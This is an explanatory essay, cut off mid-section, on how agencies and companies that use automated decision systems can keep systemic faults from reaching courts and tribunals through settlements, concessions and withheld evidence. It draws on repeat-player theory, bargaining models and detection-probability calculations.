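# When the overseen party controls which failures reach an authoritative forum

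## How can the party being overseen choose which of its failures are judged?

Courts, tribunals and appeal boards check the decisions of public agencies and companies, and automated systems make a growing share of those decisions. These bodies mostly see cases that somebody brings and that the parties have not already resolved. The organisation under challenge can often resolve a case itself by paying, changing its decision or quietly accepting a loss. The person who complained may then get everything they wanted without any public finding about the system that caused the harm. A fault that affects thousands of people can therefore stay out of view, even if the organisation treats everyone who challenges it fairly.

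The overseen party is the organisation under review. An authoritative forum is a body, such as a court, tribunal or appeal board, whose findings bind that organisation or carry official weight.

### An invented benefit case

The following case is invented. Joan has a spinal condition and applies to a public agency for a disability benefit. The agency's software uses medical records to score applications, and it counts any six months without a hospital appointment as a sign of recovery. Joan has had no appointment for eight months because she is on a waiting list. Her score is too low as a result, and the agency refuses her claim.

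She complains by telephone, and a call handler tells her to ask for an internal review. The reviewing officer works for the same agency, looks at the same score and confirms the refusal. Joan then appeals to a first-tier tribunal, the lowest independent body that can hear her. It offers merits review, which means it makes the decision again in place of the original decision-maker, using all the evidence, including anything new. An adviser helps her ask how the agency arrived at the score. On the afternoon before the hearing, the agency telephones to say it has changed its decision and will pay in full, with arrears, so the tribunal takes the case off its list.

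Escalation means moving a case from complaint or internal review to an authoritative forum, or from a lower forum to a higher one. Joan's case stopped one day before a tribunal hearing, where an outsider would have asked about the score. The tribunal might have found that a gap in appointments is no evidence of recovery, but that finding would have decided only her claim. If the agency had then appealed and lost, the appeal court's ruling would have been a precedent, a decision that later decision-makers must or usually do follow, and every applicant on a waiting list could have relied on it.

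Joan has her money without the strain of a hearing or the risk of losing. Other applicants on waiting lists learn nothing, and the tribunal does not know that the six-month rule exists. The agency's own managers may not know either, if the officer who paid her looked only at her file. The rule is still in the software. It is a systemic failure, meaning a fault in a rule, model or process that produces similar errors in many cases.

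The agency is also a repeat player, which means it faces many similar cases and can plan across all of them. Joan is a one-shotter. She rarely deals with the system and cares mainly about the result of her own case, so she has no particular reason to hold out for a ruling that would help strangers.

Britain has a real ladder much like this one for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, although people rather than software assess the claims. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the official statistics of the Department for Work and Pensions, covers 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025. Claimants asked for an internal review of about 20% of them and appealed about 7%. In 19% of those appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. For appeals about reviews of existing awards, the figure was 45%. These percentages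 imply very roughly 50,000 such reversals in each group. Tribunals ruled on perhaps one initial decision in twenty. Most of the rest never reached a tribunal because nobody appealed, so the department's reversals account for only part of what tribunals do not see.

The overseen party usually also designs the first steps for reporting a problem. Until recently, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitment to cut that to two clicks binding.

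### Six ways out of a case

Three kinds of overseen party matter for AI oversight: public agencies that use automated decisions, platforms that use automated moderation, and companies that sell AI products. These groups overlap. For example, *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. OpenAI is therefore now subject to rules that also cover the biggest social media platforms. All three groups can end a case before an authoritative forum makes a public finding, but they do so by different means.

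| Way out | Who controls it | Can the claimant refuse? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement: an agreement that ends a dispute, usually without a finding on who was right | Both sides, though the overseen party usually decides what to offer | Yes, by going on and risking a loss | A contract, often confidential; sometimes a public court order |
| Concession: giving the claimant what was asked for, with or without admitting a wider fault | The overseen party | In form, but little remains to argue about | A payment or letter in one file |
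| Reversing the decision so that the case is moot | The overseen party, subject to the forum's rules | Rarely if the reversal is complete; often if it is partial | A new decision in one file, and perhaps a line in the statistics |
| Declining to appeal a loss from an unpublished tier | The overseen party | No, the claimant has won | A ruling that outsiders cannot read and later cases need not follow |
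| Withholding evidence and losing by default | The overseen party, if nobody else holds the evidence | Usually not | A win with no finding on the merits |
| Private arbitration | The company that writes the contract | Before signing, or in an opt-out period if there is one | An award that usually stays between the parties |

Settlements vary most in what they leave behind. K, a disabled woman, accepted a low offer of Personal Independence Payment after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) telephoned her and gave her an hour to decide. She then asked the High Court to rule on such calls. *DWP to stop cold calling disabled people to make low benefit offers*, by Public Law Project, the legal charity that represented her, reports that the department refused to change the practice for more than a year and then agreed the day before the hearing, in July 2021. The court never ruled on whether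 the practice was lawful, but the settlement included a public consent order and led to new guidance for staff. It therefore dealt with a general practice, and outsiders could read its terms.

It is less clear that the practice changed. Whittaker and Sechi's *Quality Focus?* (2023) examined the 79 PIP appeals that a London law centre helped with in a year. The department reversed its decision, or offered to, in 44% of them, and in nearly all of those it did not follow the new guidance. One law centre's clients are not a representative sample, but the department published too little about such cases for anyone to check whether the same was true elsewhere.

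Reversal works through mootness, the rule or argument that a forum should not decide a case once nothing is left in dispute. For British benefits, section 9 of the Social Security Act 1998 provides that an appeal normally lapses if the department revises its decision before the tribunal decides the appeal. The department can do this until just before the hearing. Whittaker and Sechi explain that a revision that gives the claimant everything ends the appeal automatically. If the department proposes to give only part, it should first ask whether the claimant would still want to appeal.

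A well-advised claimant therefore has two options when given a partial offer, which Williams describes in *Latest offers*, an article for welfare advisers. The claimant can reject the offer and go to the hearing, where the tribunal should treat the offer as its starting point but may still award less, after giving warning. Or the claimant can accept the offer, collect the higher payment, and file a new appeal against the revised decision. Williams thinks many well-advised claimants would prefer the second option. K did not know she could accept and appeal again, and most PIP claimants have no representative to tell them.

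Only the losing side can decide not to appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an investigation of four Australian agencies, found that the agencies were reluctant to appeal Tribunal decisions they did not consider significant, even when they thought the decisions were wrong. They paid the person or corrected that person's case, and accepted that Tribunal rulings can be inconsistent. This is sensible when the dispute is about one person's facts, but if the loss depended on a general rule, the rule stays in place for everyone else. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, continued despite hundreds of losses at the Tribunal.

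The best figures on losing by default come from disputes with online platforms. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but need not follow its decisions. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed material, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user without reviewing the content. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026 were such defaults.

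How often a platform could force a default depended on who else had the evidence. If a user objected to a post the platform had left up, the Centre could open the link and look, and only about a third of those decisions were defaults. For posts the platform had taken down, about two-thirds were defaults. For account suspensions, the Centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes on the content. Google has not improved much. It sent two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) shows.

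Arbitration differs from the other five because the company arranges it before anything has gone wrong. A clause in the terms of service sends later disputes to a private decision-maker, and a customer who wants the product generally has to accept the clause, unless local consumer law forbids such terms. The arbitrator may well rule against the company and give careful reasons, but those reasons rarely reach other customers and do not bind the next arbitrator.

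### Correcting one case and revealing a fault

People ask a forum both to correct individual cases and to expose faults that affect many cases, including those of people who never complained. Sir Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, held that merits review is meant to provide both individual justice and "an improvement in primary administrative decision-making". For platform disputes, DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) similarly distinguishes the outcome for the user and the platform's compliance from any benefit beyond the immediate case.

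Correcting an error requires only the right outcome for one person, while detecting it requires somebody to work out how it arose and say so where others can read it. When the agency concedes a case, the person gets the right outcome, but the tribunal no longer has occasion to inquire into the error. The agency could pay Joan without anyone mentioning the six-month rule, and the more promptly and fully it pays people like her, the less reason a tribunal has to ask what went wrong.

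When an Australian tribunal did decide some cases, it sent several debts back to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, for recalculation. Those decisions raised doubts about income apportionment, a method of assigning a person's earnings to benefit periods. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Apportionment, robodebt and incapacity* (2023) reports that the agency then paused about 13,000 debt reviews, and that faulty calculations had potentially affected another 87,000 files. The Ombudsman then began two own-motion investigations, which a reviewer can open without a complaint or an appeal. Had the agency waived the debts of the people who appealed, the method might have escaped notice for much longer. Detecting the problem did not guarantee that it would be fixed, however. In October 2024, after a further Tribunal decision had cast doubt on the way it recalculated debts, the responsible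 department announced that it would keep using its own interpretation of the law.

The best reply to the worry about concessions is probably that an agency can still learn from a case it has conceded, but there is little evidence so far that agencies do. None of the four agencies that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated put much emphasis on analysing settled cases, even though settlements made up about three-quarters of the tribunal caseload at two of them. Services Australia's *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* now promises a legal review of every decision that the Tribunal changes, but a case that settles first may leave nothing for that review to examine. Outsiders also cannot check what an agency learns internally.

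Decided cases can also mislead when they differ systematically from all the cases that occurred, a distortion called a selection effect. In the suspension disputes before Appeals Centre Europe, users won every default but only 35% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. Neither figure gives the true error rate for suspensions, because the Centre decided the defaults without seeing the content, and the platforms determined which cases had content for it to see. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Centre, told Courthouse News that it was beginning to see recurring failures across thousands of disputes, but he stopped short of calling the platforms systematically non-compliant.

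### Control without any intent to hide

All of this can happen without a cover-up. Australian agencies have a legal duty to avoid litigation where they can, so an agency that settles early may only be following the rules. Of the applications against the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme, 98% end without a Tribunal decision. The agency told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that applicants often produce new evidence once a tribunal case is under way, which gives it grounds to reconsider. The British department said in 2021 that it wanted more PIP appeals to lapse to spare claimants the strain of a hearing. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said the company refused to share material because the Appeals Centre lacked privacy safeguards.

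A forum's own procedures can also let the overseen party avoid a judgment. Appeals Centre Europe now lets users give a platform the chance to reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it, and presents this as an improvement for users. It probably is, because a user who wants an account back gains little from waiting about two months for a reasoned decision.

Overseen parties often do not keep the information needed to tell a benign reversal from a strategic one. When the Australian tribunal reviewed benefit decisions a second time, up to 81% of cases settled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish why, partly because the agencies generally did not record detailed reasons for settling.

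## Why do organisations with many similar cases give up some of them?

An organisation that faces thousands of similar disputes has a reason to settle that its opponents usually lack. A ruling in one case can change what all the others cost, so the organisation may pay far more than the claim is worth to avoid a bad ruling. The same incentive can also make it fight a case it could have ended cheaply. Legal scholars worked this out long before automated decisions were common, mostly by studying insurers, manufacturers and government departments.

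### Two kinds of party

The terms repeat player and one-shotter come from Galanter's *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay on why litigation in America did so little to shift advantages from the strong to the weak. He offered it as conjecture based on scattered studies. A repeat player, typically an insurance company or a prosecutor, has many similar cases, little at stake in any one of them, and the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter's claim is either very large for the person who brings it, like a serious injury claim, or too small to justify the cost of enforcing it.

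Most people are between these extremes, and the distinction is not the same as the one between rich and poor. A wealthy person facing a single criminal charge is a one-shotter. A destitute alcoholic whom the police arrest repeatedly is in court constantly, but has no means of planning ahead.

Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players. Three come from experience: repeat players write the contracts and keep the records that matter later, they have specialists on hand and can start each new case at low cost, and they get to know the court's staff. Two come from having many cases. A repeat player can risk a total loss in one case to get a better average result across all of them, and its reputation makes its threats to go to trial more believable.

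The other four advantages concern rules. A repeat player can lobby for favourable rules, tell which ones will change what people actually do, and pay to get the helpful ones put into practice. It can also "play for rules" in litigation, valuing a case for its effect on later cases as well as for the money at stake.

This last advantage leads him to predict that repeat players will settle where they expect an unfavourable rule and go to trial or appeal where they expect a favourable one. He expects one-shotters to be willing to trade the chance of making good law for money. If both sides behave this way, precedents will tend to favour repeat players even if every judge is impartial.

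Galanter took his clearest example from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith Act. The dealers mostly wanted money, while the manufacturers wanted favourable interpretations of the Act to guide their staff. The manufacturers could therefore settle cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest. It could make sense for them to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. According to Macaulay, this produced a run of cases favourable to the manufacturers.

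A survey of Detroit residents also gave some evidence that one-shotters care little about rulings. It asked residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Of those whose problem was with a public organisation, 9% wanted justice or vindication of their legal rights, and of those in dispute with a landlord, none did. Of those whose problem was discrimination, 31% did, so discrimination claims may be harder to buy off than most others.

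Galanter qualifies the theory considerably in his footnotes. He did not think rules were the main influence on settlement policy, since the parties disagree about the rule in only a small fraction of cases. Organisations also act through employees, whose interests may differ from their employer's. Insurers sometimes took large cases to trial when settling would have been better for the company, because a big settlement could damage an employee's career. They tended to overpay small claims, partly because their staff were under pressure to close files.

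### The price of a bad ruling

A simple bargaining model with invented figures shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose a woman sues a company for 100,000 over harm caused by its automated system. Both sides think she has a 60% chance of winning, and each would spend 20,000 on a trial. On average, a trial is worth 60,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 to her and costs the company 60,000 + 20,000 = 80,000. Both would be better off settling for any amount between 40,000 and 80,000, so they might agree on 60,000.

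Now suppose 1,000 other people have similar claims, each of which would cost the company 10,000 more after an adverse ruling. Losing the case would then cost the company another 10 million, which adds 0.6 × 10 million = 6 million to the expected cost of a trial. The most it would pay to settle rises from 80,000 to 6.08 million.

The woman would still accept as little as 40,000, because she gains nothing from the other claims. If she does not know about them, the company can probably still settle for about 60,000, as it would for an ordinary claim, and avoid an expected loss of 6 million.

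Even paying her the full 100,000 would be a bargain. This matters for public agencies because they often cannot negotiate the amount. In Joan's invented case, the agency owed her a fixed benefit, and paying it in full would cost far less than a ruling that covered every applicant on a waiting list.

The company's motive is hard to infer from a settlement like this, because it would have been willing to pay 60,000 to save the cost of a trial even if there had been no other claims. An offer above 120,000 would be better evidence that it was concerned about other claims, since that is the most the woman's case could cost the company. But the company has no reason to offer so much unless she knows what the ruling is worth to it.

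### What secrecy is worth

News of a settlement can also attract claims. Galanter assumed that settlements do not act as precedents, but noted that this was less true of car injury claims, where he understood them to have "a kind of precedent value". Settlements can have this effect wherever claimants or their lawyers share information.

Suppose a share q of the 1,000 other people learn of the 60,000 settlement and obtain the same amount. Settling now costs the company 60,000 + 60,000,000q, while a trial costs 6.08 million on average. Settling is cheaper only if q is below about 10%, or roughly 100 people. The limit is this low because each additional settlement costs 60,000, whereas an adverse ruling costs only 10,000 per person and may never happen.

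| Share of the others who find out | Cost of settling openly | Cheaper course without secrecy | Most that complete secrecy is worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.06 million | Settle | 3.00 million |
| 10% | 6.06 million | Settle, but only just | 6.00 million |
| 20% | 12.06 million | Go to trial | 6.02 million |

If 5% of the others would find out, the company settles with or without a confidentiality clause, and the clause only saves it money. If 20% would find out, the company settles only if it can keep the terms secret. A ban on confidential settlements would therefore just make the settlement more expensive in the first case, but would lead to a trial in the second.

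The claimant may be able to charge for her silence. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models a defendant who knows how culpable it is and whether other victims exist, and a claimant who initially knows neither. She offers the defendant a choice of settlements, one of them confidential. The mere possibility of other victims strengthens her bargaining position, because later lawsuits are more likely if the outcome of her case is visible.

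Later claimants may lose from such a deal. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational Externalities in Settlement Bargaining*, pointed out that an early lawsuit can alert other victims and help them judge how culpable the defendant is. Confidentiality takes some of that information away. They also found that the early claimant's demand for a confidential deal obscures the defendant's culpability, so outsiders should be careful about treating a confidentiality clause as evidence of serious fault, even though one might expect only the most culpable defendants to pay for one.

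A public agency may not need a confidentiality clause. If it reverses its decision in one case and publishes nothing, other claimants are unlikely to hear about it.

The numbers depend on several simplifications:

- Both sides agree on the probability of winning and are indifferent to risk. Priest and Klein's well-known model of which cases reach trial drops the first of these assumptions.
- The other 1,000 claims are identical, and the people who learn of the settlement would otherwise have received nothing.
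- A settlement always ends the case, and a ruling always becomes known and affects later claims.
- The company loses from an adverse ruling but gains nothing from a favourable one.

Dropping the last assumption makes the biggest difference.

### When it pays to fight

Suppose a win for the company would make each of the other claims 10,000 cheaper. If the woman still has a 0.6 probability of winning, the company still wants to settle and would pay up to 2.08 million. But if her probability is only 0.3, the company expects to gain 4 million from the effect on other claims, far more than the 50,000 it expects her own case to cost. It would rather go to trial than have her drop the claim for nothing. With these figures, the company starts to prefer a trial when her probability of winning falls just below one half.

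Repeat players have reason to avoid rulings they expect to lose and to seek rulings they expect to win, as Macaulay's car manufacturers did. In the cases that matter most to them, they may therefore pay people with strong claims to settle and let the weak claims go to a hearing.

Reputation is another reason to fight. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer observed in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) that a repeat player that gives in too easily may face higher demands in the next case. They quoted Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in a 1995 discrimination case that employers have an incentive to invest heavily in their defence to deter other claims.

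Early settlement can produce the lawsuits it was meant to prevent. *A dynamic model of lawsuit joinder and settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2011) considers two people who could sue the same defendant and combine their cases. Without early settlement offers, some potential claimants wait to see whether anyone else sues, and some who file early drop their cases if nobody joins them. When the defendant can make early offers to discourage further suits, the model produces a "gold rush" of cases. In the invented example, settling stops being worthwhile if it attracts more than about 100 new claims at 60,000 each.

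A repeat player can want to look tough and also to avoid a particular ruling, and a quiet settlement lets it do both. Grossman and colleagues expected repeat players to settle quietly when they feared a bad rule. If they are right, outsiders are least likely to hear about the most damaging cases.

### Which rules get challenged?

In 1977, the economist Paul Rubin proposed a theory of how litigants' choices shape the law, and the legal scholar George Priest proposed a modified version that year. Both wanted to explain the claim, associated with Posner, that judge-made law tends to be economically efficient, meaning roughly that it maximises total wealth. Their explanations relied on which disputes people take to court rather than on judges' wisdom.

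*Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) summarises Rubin's and Priest's arguments about how litigation changes inefficient rules. Rubin started from the premise that most cases settle and only litigated cases can change the law. He argued that an inefficient rule costs one side more in future cases than it gains the other, so the losing side is less willing to settle and keeps challenging the rule. Priest argued that inefficient rules make disputes more expensive, so more disputes go to trial and judges have more chances to replace the rules. His argument does not require either party to care about precedent.

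*Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) distinguishes three situations. If both sides have a substantial interest in future cases, litigation tends to produce efficient rules. If neither does, nobody has a reason to litigate for a better rule, and the law stays as it is. If only one side does, precedents come to favour that side, whether or not the result is efficient. An agency or company that faces a series of one-shotters is in the third situation.

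The invented example also shows what changes when both sides have a stake in the ruling. Suppose a union represents all 1,000 other people and brings the woman's case, and it values a favourable ruling at 10,000 for each of them. The least it would accept rises from 40,000 to 6.04 million, while the company would still pay at most 6.08 million, so they can still settle, but no longer cheaply. If the ruling is worth 11,000 to each person, the union wants at least 6.64 million and the case goes to trial. This is Rubin's mechanism, in which the two sides cannot agree on a price because the practice costs the union's side more than it saves the company.

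English nuisance law may be a historical example of one-sided stakes. In the early nineteenth century, both sides in a dispute were generally landowners with similar interests, and a victim of a nuisance could get a remedy fairly easily. By the end of the century, industrial firms were polluting the property of individuals who each had much less at stake, and the law had moved in the firms' favour. Rubin reads this as support for his theory, but he acknowledges that people may also have tolerated pollution because they valued industrial growth. The example therefore does not isolate the effect of repeat players.

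Critics of the theory pointed out that challenging a rule and losing can strengthen it, so a party that dislikes a well-established rule may do better to leave it alone or lobby the legislature. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, argued that the law will favour whichever side can most easily organise and pay for litigation, regardless of efficiency. By 1998, Rubin accepted that these models had failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient. He still thought the focus on litigants was right, because judges can decide only the cases that come before them.

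### Repeat players on the claimants' side

Hirshleifer's point can also work in claimants' favour, since they can organise too. Rubin notes that the car dealers had associations that lobbied and went to court. He also found that outside groups had filed briefs in four of the six cases he examined on unfair contract terms. Galanter counted unions as repeat players, along with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation with its own lawyers. K's challenge to the British department's telephone offers is a more recent example. The dispute over her own benefit was a one-off, but the legal charity that represented her had an interest in how the department treated other claimants.

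Claimants' lawyers are a less reliable counterweight. They see many similar cases, so they can build expertise and recognise a recurring fault. But as Galanter explained, professional ethics prevent a lawyer from sacrificing one client's interests to get a better rule for the others. A company can give up ten cases to win the eleventh, but a lawyer whose client wants to accept a generous offer cannot refuse it because the case would have made a useful precedent.

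Lawyers can still choose their clients and, over time, change the law. Rubin cites his work with Martin Bailey, in which they credited claimants' lawyers with shaping modern American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries and other wrongs.

Not having to pay a lawyer in advance helps claimants. Under a contingent fee, the lawyer takes a share of the winnings and charges nothing for a loss. Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, studied injury claims in New York City and found that people in poorer areas claimed at a higher rate than people in wealthier ones, partly because they were more likely to be injured. The difference appeared only in smaller claims.

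This is good evidence that contingent fees can get poorer people into the legal system, at least for injuries. Kaplan and Paldor (2023), in *Social Justice and the Structure of the Litigation System*, are much more pessimistic about American litigation as a whole. They think costs and corporate repeat players deny most people effective access. The two views are compatible if contingent fees work mainly where there are damages to share. A lawyer paid a contingent fee has little reason to turn down a good settlement to get a ruling, unless the ruling would help with enough future clients.

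Groups that exist to change the law have a stronger reason to hold out. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (Epp, 1999) reviewed research on what happens when weaker parties organise. One study found that the American government's legal services programme was necessary to get legal issues about poverty onto the courts' agenda. Another found that legal services lawyers helped establish a right to housing for homeless families in some states. Experienced representatives, whether or not they were lawyers, also improved individual claimants' results before administrative tribunals.

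### What later tests found

Later research mostly supports the broad claim that repeat players do better. Epp described the poor results of individuals against organisations as one of the most consistent findings in law and society research. Most of these studies compared individuals with organisations rather than measuring repeat play directly, and they usually lacked good data on each side's resources or the stakes.

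There were exceptions. Judges on some activist high courts systematically helped weaker parties, although those parties could struggle to enforce their victories in lower courts. In American tax audits, businesses that hired expert representatives did worse than they would have without them, apparently because they lost the auditor's trust. Large Russian companies often sued similar companies, although Galanter's theory would have predicted that they would settle privately. Epp attributed this to economic disruption, which had made long-term business relationships less dependable.

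In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Eisenberg and Farber used more than 200,000 American federal civil cases to test a theory about who decides to sue. Cases brought by individuals went to trial more often than other cases, and the claimants won less often. The low win rate fits the idea that individuals are at a disadvantage. The high trial rate fits less well with Galanter's expectation that one-shotters would be willing to accept a settlement. Perhaps the individuals who sue are unusually willing to litigate, while others with equally good claims never file. The study compared individuals with other claimants, so it provides little evidence on whether wealth itself makes the difference.

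None of these results directly tests the claim that organisations settle when they fear a bad rule. An organisation could win most of its trials because it settles its weakest cases, because it has better lawyers, or because the law already favours it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how strong the settled cases were, and court records rarely show this. It can also be difficult to decide who won, because, as Grossman and colleagues pointed out, a party can lose in court and still get much of what it wanted, or win something it could have obtained without suing.

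The closest evidence in Epp's review is Catherine Albiston's work on laws that give people new rights. She suggested that the way precedents develop under these laws probably favours repeat players, even when their opponents win individual disputes. Galanter predicted this pattern, but the evidence covers only one body of law and the conclusion is tentative.

Organisations have also responded to better-equipped claimants by handling more disputes themselves. Lauren Edelman and Mark Suchman, whose work Epp discusses, found that large organisations increasingly had internal systems for resolving complaints, especially about employment discrimination, where individuals had become much better able to threaten a lawsuit. The mediators came almost entirely from management and had strong incentives to take its side. But the organisations also needed employees to see the process as reasonably fair,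 which put some limit on how far the mediators could favour management.

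## What can an overseer infer from the cases that reach it?

An overseen party that wants to keep a fault away from an authoritative forum has to concede nearly every case that could reveal it, because one missed case may expose the fault. How thorough the party needs to be depends on the number of complaints and on whether anyone can compare the decisions.

### One fault and 1,000 complaints

A public agency uses software to make 100,000 benefit decisions. One faulty rule makes 5,000 of them (5%) wrong. Most of the people affected never complain. Of the 1,000 people who do complain, 100 have good cause, all because of that rule. The agency concedes a share c of those 100 complaints and contests all the other complaints until the forum decides them.

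At c = 0.95, an average of 5 good cases would reach the forum among 905, or about 0.6%. If the agency had conceded nothing, 10% would have been good. Anyone who judged the agency by its results at the forum would think its decisions were almost always right.

The distortion arises because the agency concedes only good complaints. If it settled 95% of all complaints regardless of merit, the forum would expect 5 good cases among 50, still a 10% share. But it would have no more good cases to learn from than before. A forum can therefore have an accurate win rate without a good chance of finding the fault, or the reverse.

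To calculate the chance of finding the fault, suppose the agency concedes each good complaint with probability c, independently of the others. It concedes all 100 with probability c^100, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − c^100. If one decided case is enough to expose the fault, this is the chance of detection. If the forum needs five matching cases to recognise a pattern, the chance is lower:

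1 − Σ C(100, k) (1 − c)^k c^(100 − k), summing over k from 0 to 4.

| Share of good complaints conceded | Good cases the forum expects | Good cases as a share of all it sees | Chance that at least one gets through | Chance that at least five do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 99% | 56% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.2% | 87% | 5% |
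| 99% | 1 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 10% | Almost zero |

Raising c from 0.95 to 0.99 means the agency pays about four more people without a hearing. That small change lowers the chance of five matching cases from over 50% to well under 1%.

The number of good cases that get through matters more than the concession rate. If an agency receives 1,000 good complaints and has a 99.9% chance of conceding each one, independently of the others, there is still a 63% chance that at least one reaches the forum. Under that assumption, faults that produce many complaints are harder to keep out of a forum. But the agency's decisions may not be independent. If it has identified the rule behind the complaints and told its staff to concede every case that involves it, none may reach the forum, however many people complain.

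The example also assumes a fixed number of complaints, although the prospect of a settlement can affect who complains. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) describes a victim who could win 100,000 dollars at trial, but only after spending 45,000 on preparation and 60,000 on the trial itself. He would lose money by going to trial, so he would never start if settlement were impossible. He would start if he expected to settle for 90,000. Banning settlements might therefore not send all 100 good cases to the forum, because some of those people might not complain.

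### Why one case is often not enough

A tribunal can correct a decision without working out why it was wrong. In a merits review, it can find that a claimant is disabled and award the benefit without asking how the software scored her. The ruling then looks like the correction of an ordinary mistake, and people suspect a common cause only after several similar rulings.

Somebody also has to see those decisions together. Suppose the forum publishes a random one in five of its decisions. At c = 0.95, a good complaint then has a 1% chance of leading to a published decision, the same as if the forum published everything and the agency conceded 99% of good complaints. An outsider who needs five matching cases would almost never find them.

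Judges may be no better able to notice the pattern if they do not read one another's decisions. If five good cases are assigned at random among 50 judges, the chance that any judge sees at least two of them is about 19%. A clerk who read all five would be much more likely to notice the pattern than any of the judges.

Researchers who study decided cases have the same difficulty. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, describes disputes as a pyramid with appeals near the top, and suggests that the base is particularly wide in discrimination law. A researcher who reads only published opinions misses the disputes that the parties chose not to pursue and the decisions that the courts chose not to publish.

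So far the agency has conceded good complaints at random. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 good complaints would reveal the rule, because only those claimants have obtained their scores and the data behind them. If the agency concedes 95% of good complaints at random, at least one revealing case reaches the forum with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If it concedes just those 10 and fights the rest, none of them reach it. The forum then sees 90 good cases among 990, close to the true 10%, and the agency has conceded only 1% of complaints, so neither its win rate nor its concession rate would look suspicious.

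Keeping revealing cases from the overseer takes some skill. If there were ten such cases and the agency had a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be 65%. To pick out these cases reliably, staff would probably have to know about the rule. But something similar could happen without any plan, because complaints with good evidence are also the easiest to concede.

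### What a random audit would find

If 5% of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, an auditor who draws 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one wrong decision, and will find three on average. To have the same chance of finding five matching errors, the auditor would need to draw about 180.

Concessions barely change the audit's chance of finding a wrong decision. Even if the agency concedes all 100 good complaints and corrects those decisions before the audit, 4,900 wrong decisions remain and the chance of finding one is still about 95%. To reduce it to 10%, the agency would have to correct about 4,800 of the 5,000 errors, which would fix most of the problem.

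An audit that finds no errors is also informative. If 60 randomly selected decisions contain none, the overall error rate is probably below 5%. A forum that has seen no strong cases against the agency cannot draw a similar conclusion, because the agency may have conceded them all before they reached it.

These figures depend on what the auditor can see and recognise:

- The auditor needs a complete list of decisions and has to choose the sample. If the agency supplies the files, it can leave out the awkward ones.
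- Each file has to contain enough evidence to show what the right decision would have been. A score with no record of its inputs may not.
- The auditor has to recognise an error on sight. If half of them go unnoticed, the chance of finding one in 60 decisions falls to 78%, and it takes about 120 decisions to restore it to 95%.
- False alarms have to be rare. An auditor who wrongly faulted 5% of correct decisions would report about three imaginary errors alongside the three real ones.

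Finding an error is also easier than finding its cause. Three wrong decisions might have three different causes, and the auditor would have to trace each one back through the software to find the rule.

Complaints are better than audits at revealing rare, serious faults. If a fault affected only 50 of the 100,000 people, a sample of 60 would catch it about 3% of the time, and an auditor would need roughly 6,000 decisions for a 95% chance. A complaint from one badly harmed person could reveal it with much less work. An overseer concerned with both kinds of fault would want complaints as well as audits, and might sample more heavily among the people most likely to suffer serious harm.

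Random sampling might also work inside litigation. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (Abramowicz, 2025) reports that the American Supreme Court has largely ruled out deciding mass claims by statistics. It suggests that claimants could voluntarily transfer their claims to a single legal entity, which would present a random sample of them as evidence. The company could not then easily buy off the most revealing claims one at a time. But this would include only people who knew they had a claim, and in the invented example 4,900 of the 5,000 victims never complained.

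### What can win rates reveal?

Overseers rarely have a random sample, but they often know how many cases each side won. Priest and Klein (1984) set out the standard theory of what such figures mean in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They represented each dispute as a point on a line, with the legal standard at a fixed place on it. The claimant would win any case on one side of the standard and lose any case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where the case lies, so each estimates its position with some random error.

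The case goes to trial if the claimant is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance of winning. C is the total cost of a trial to both sides, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

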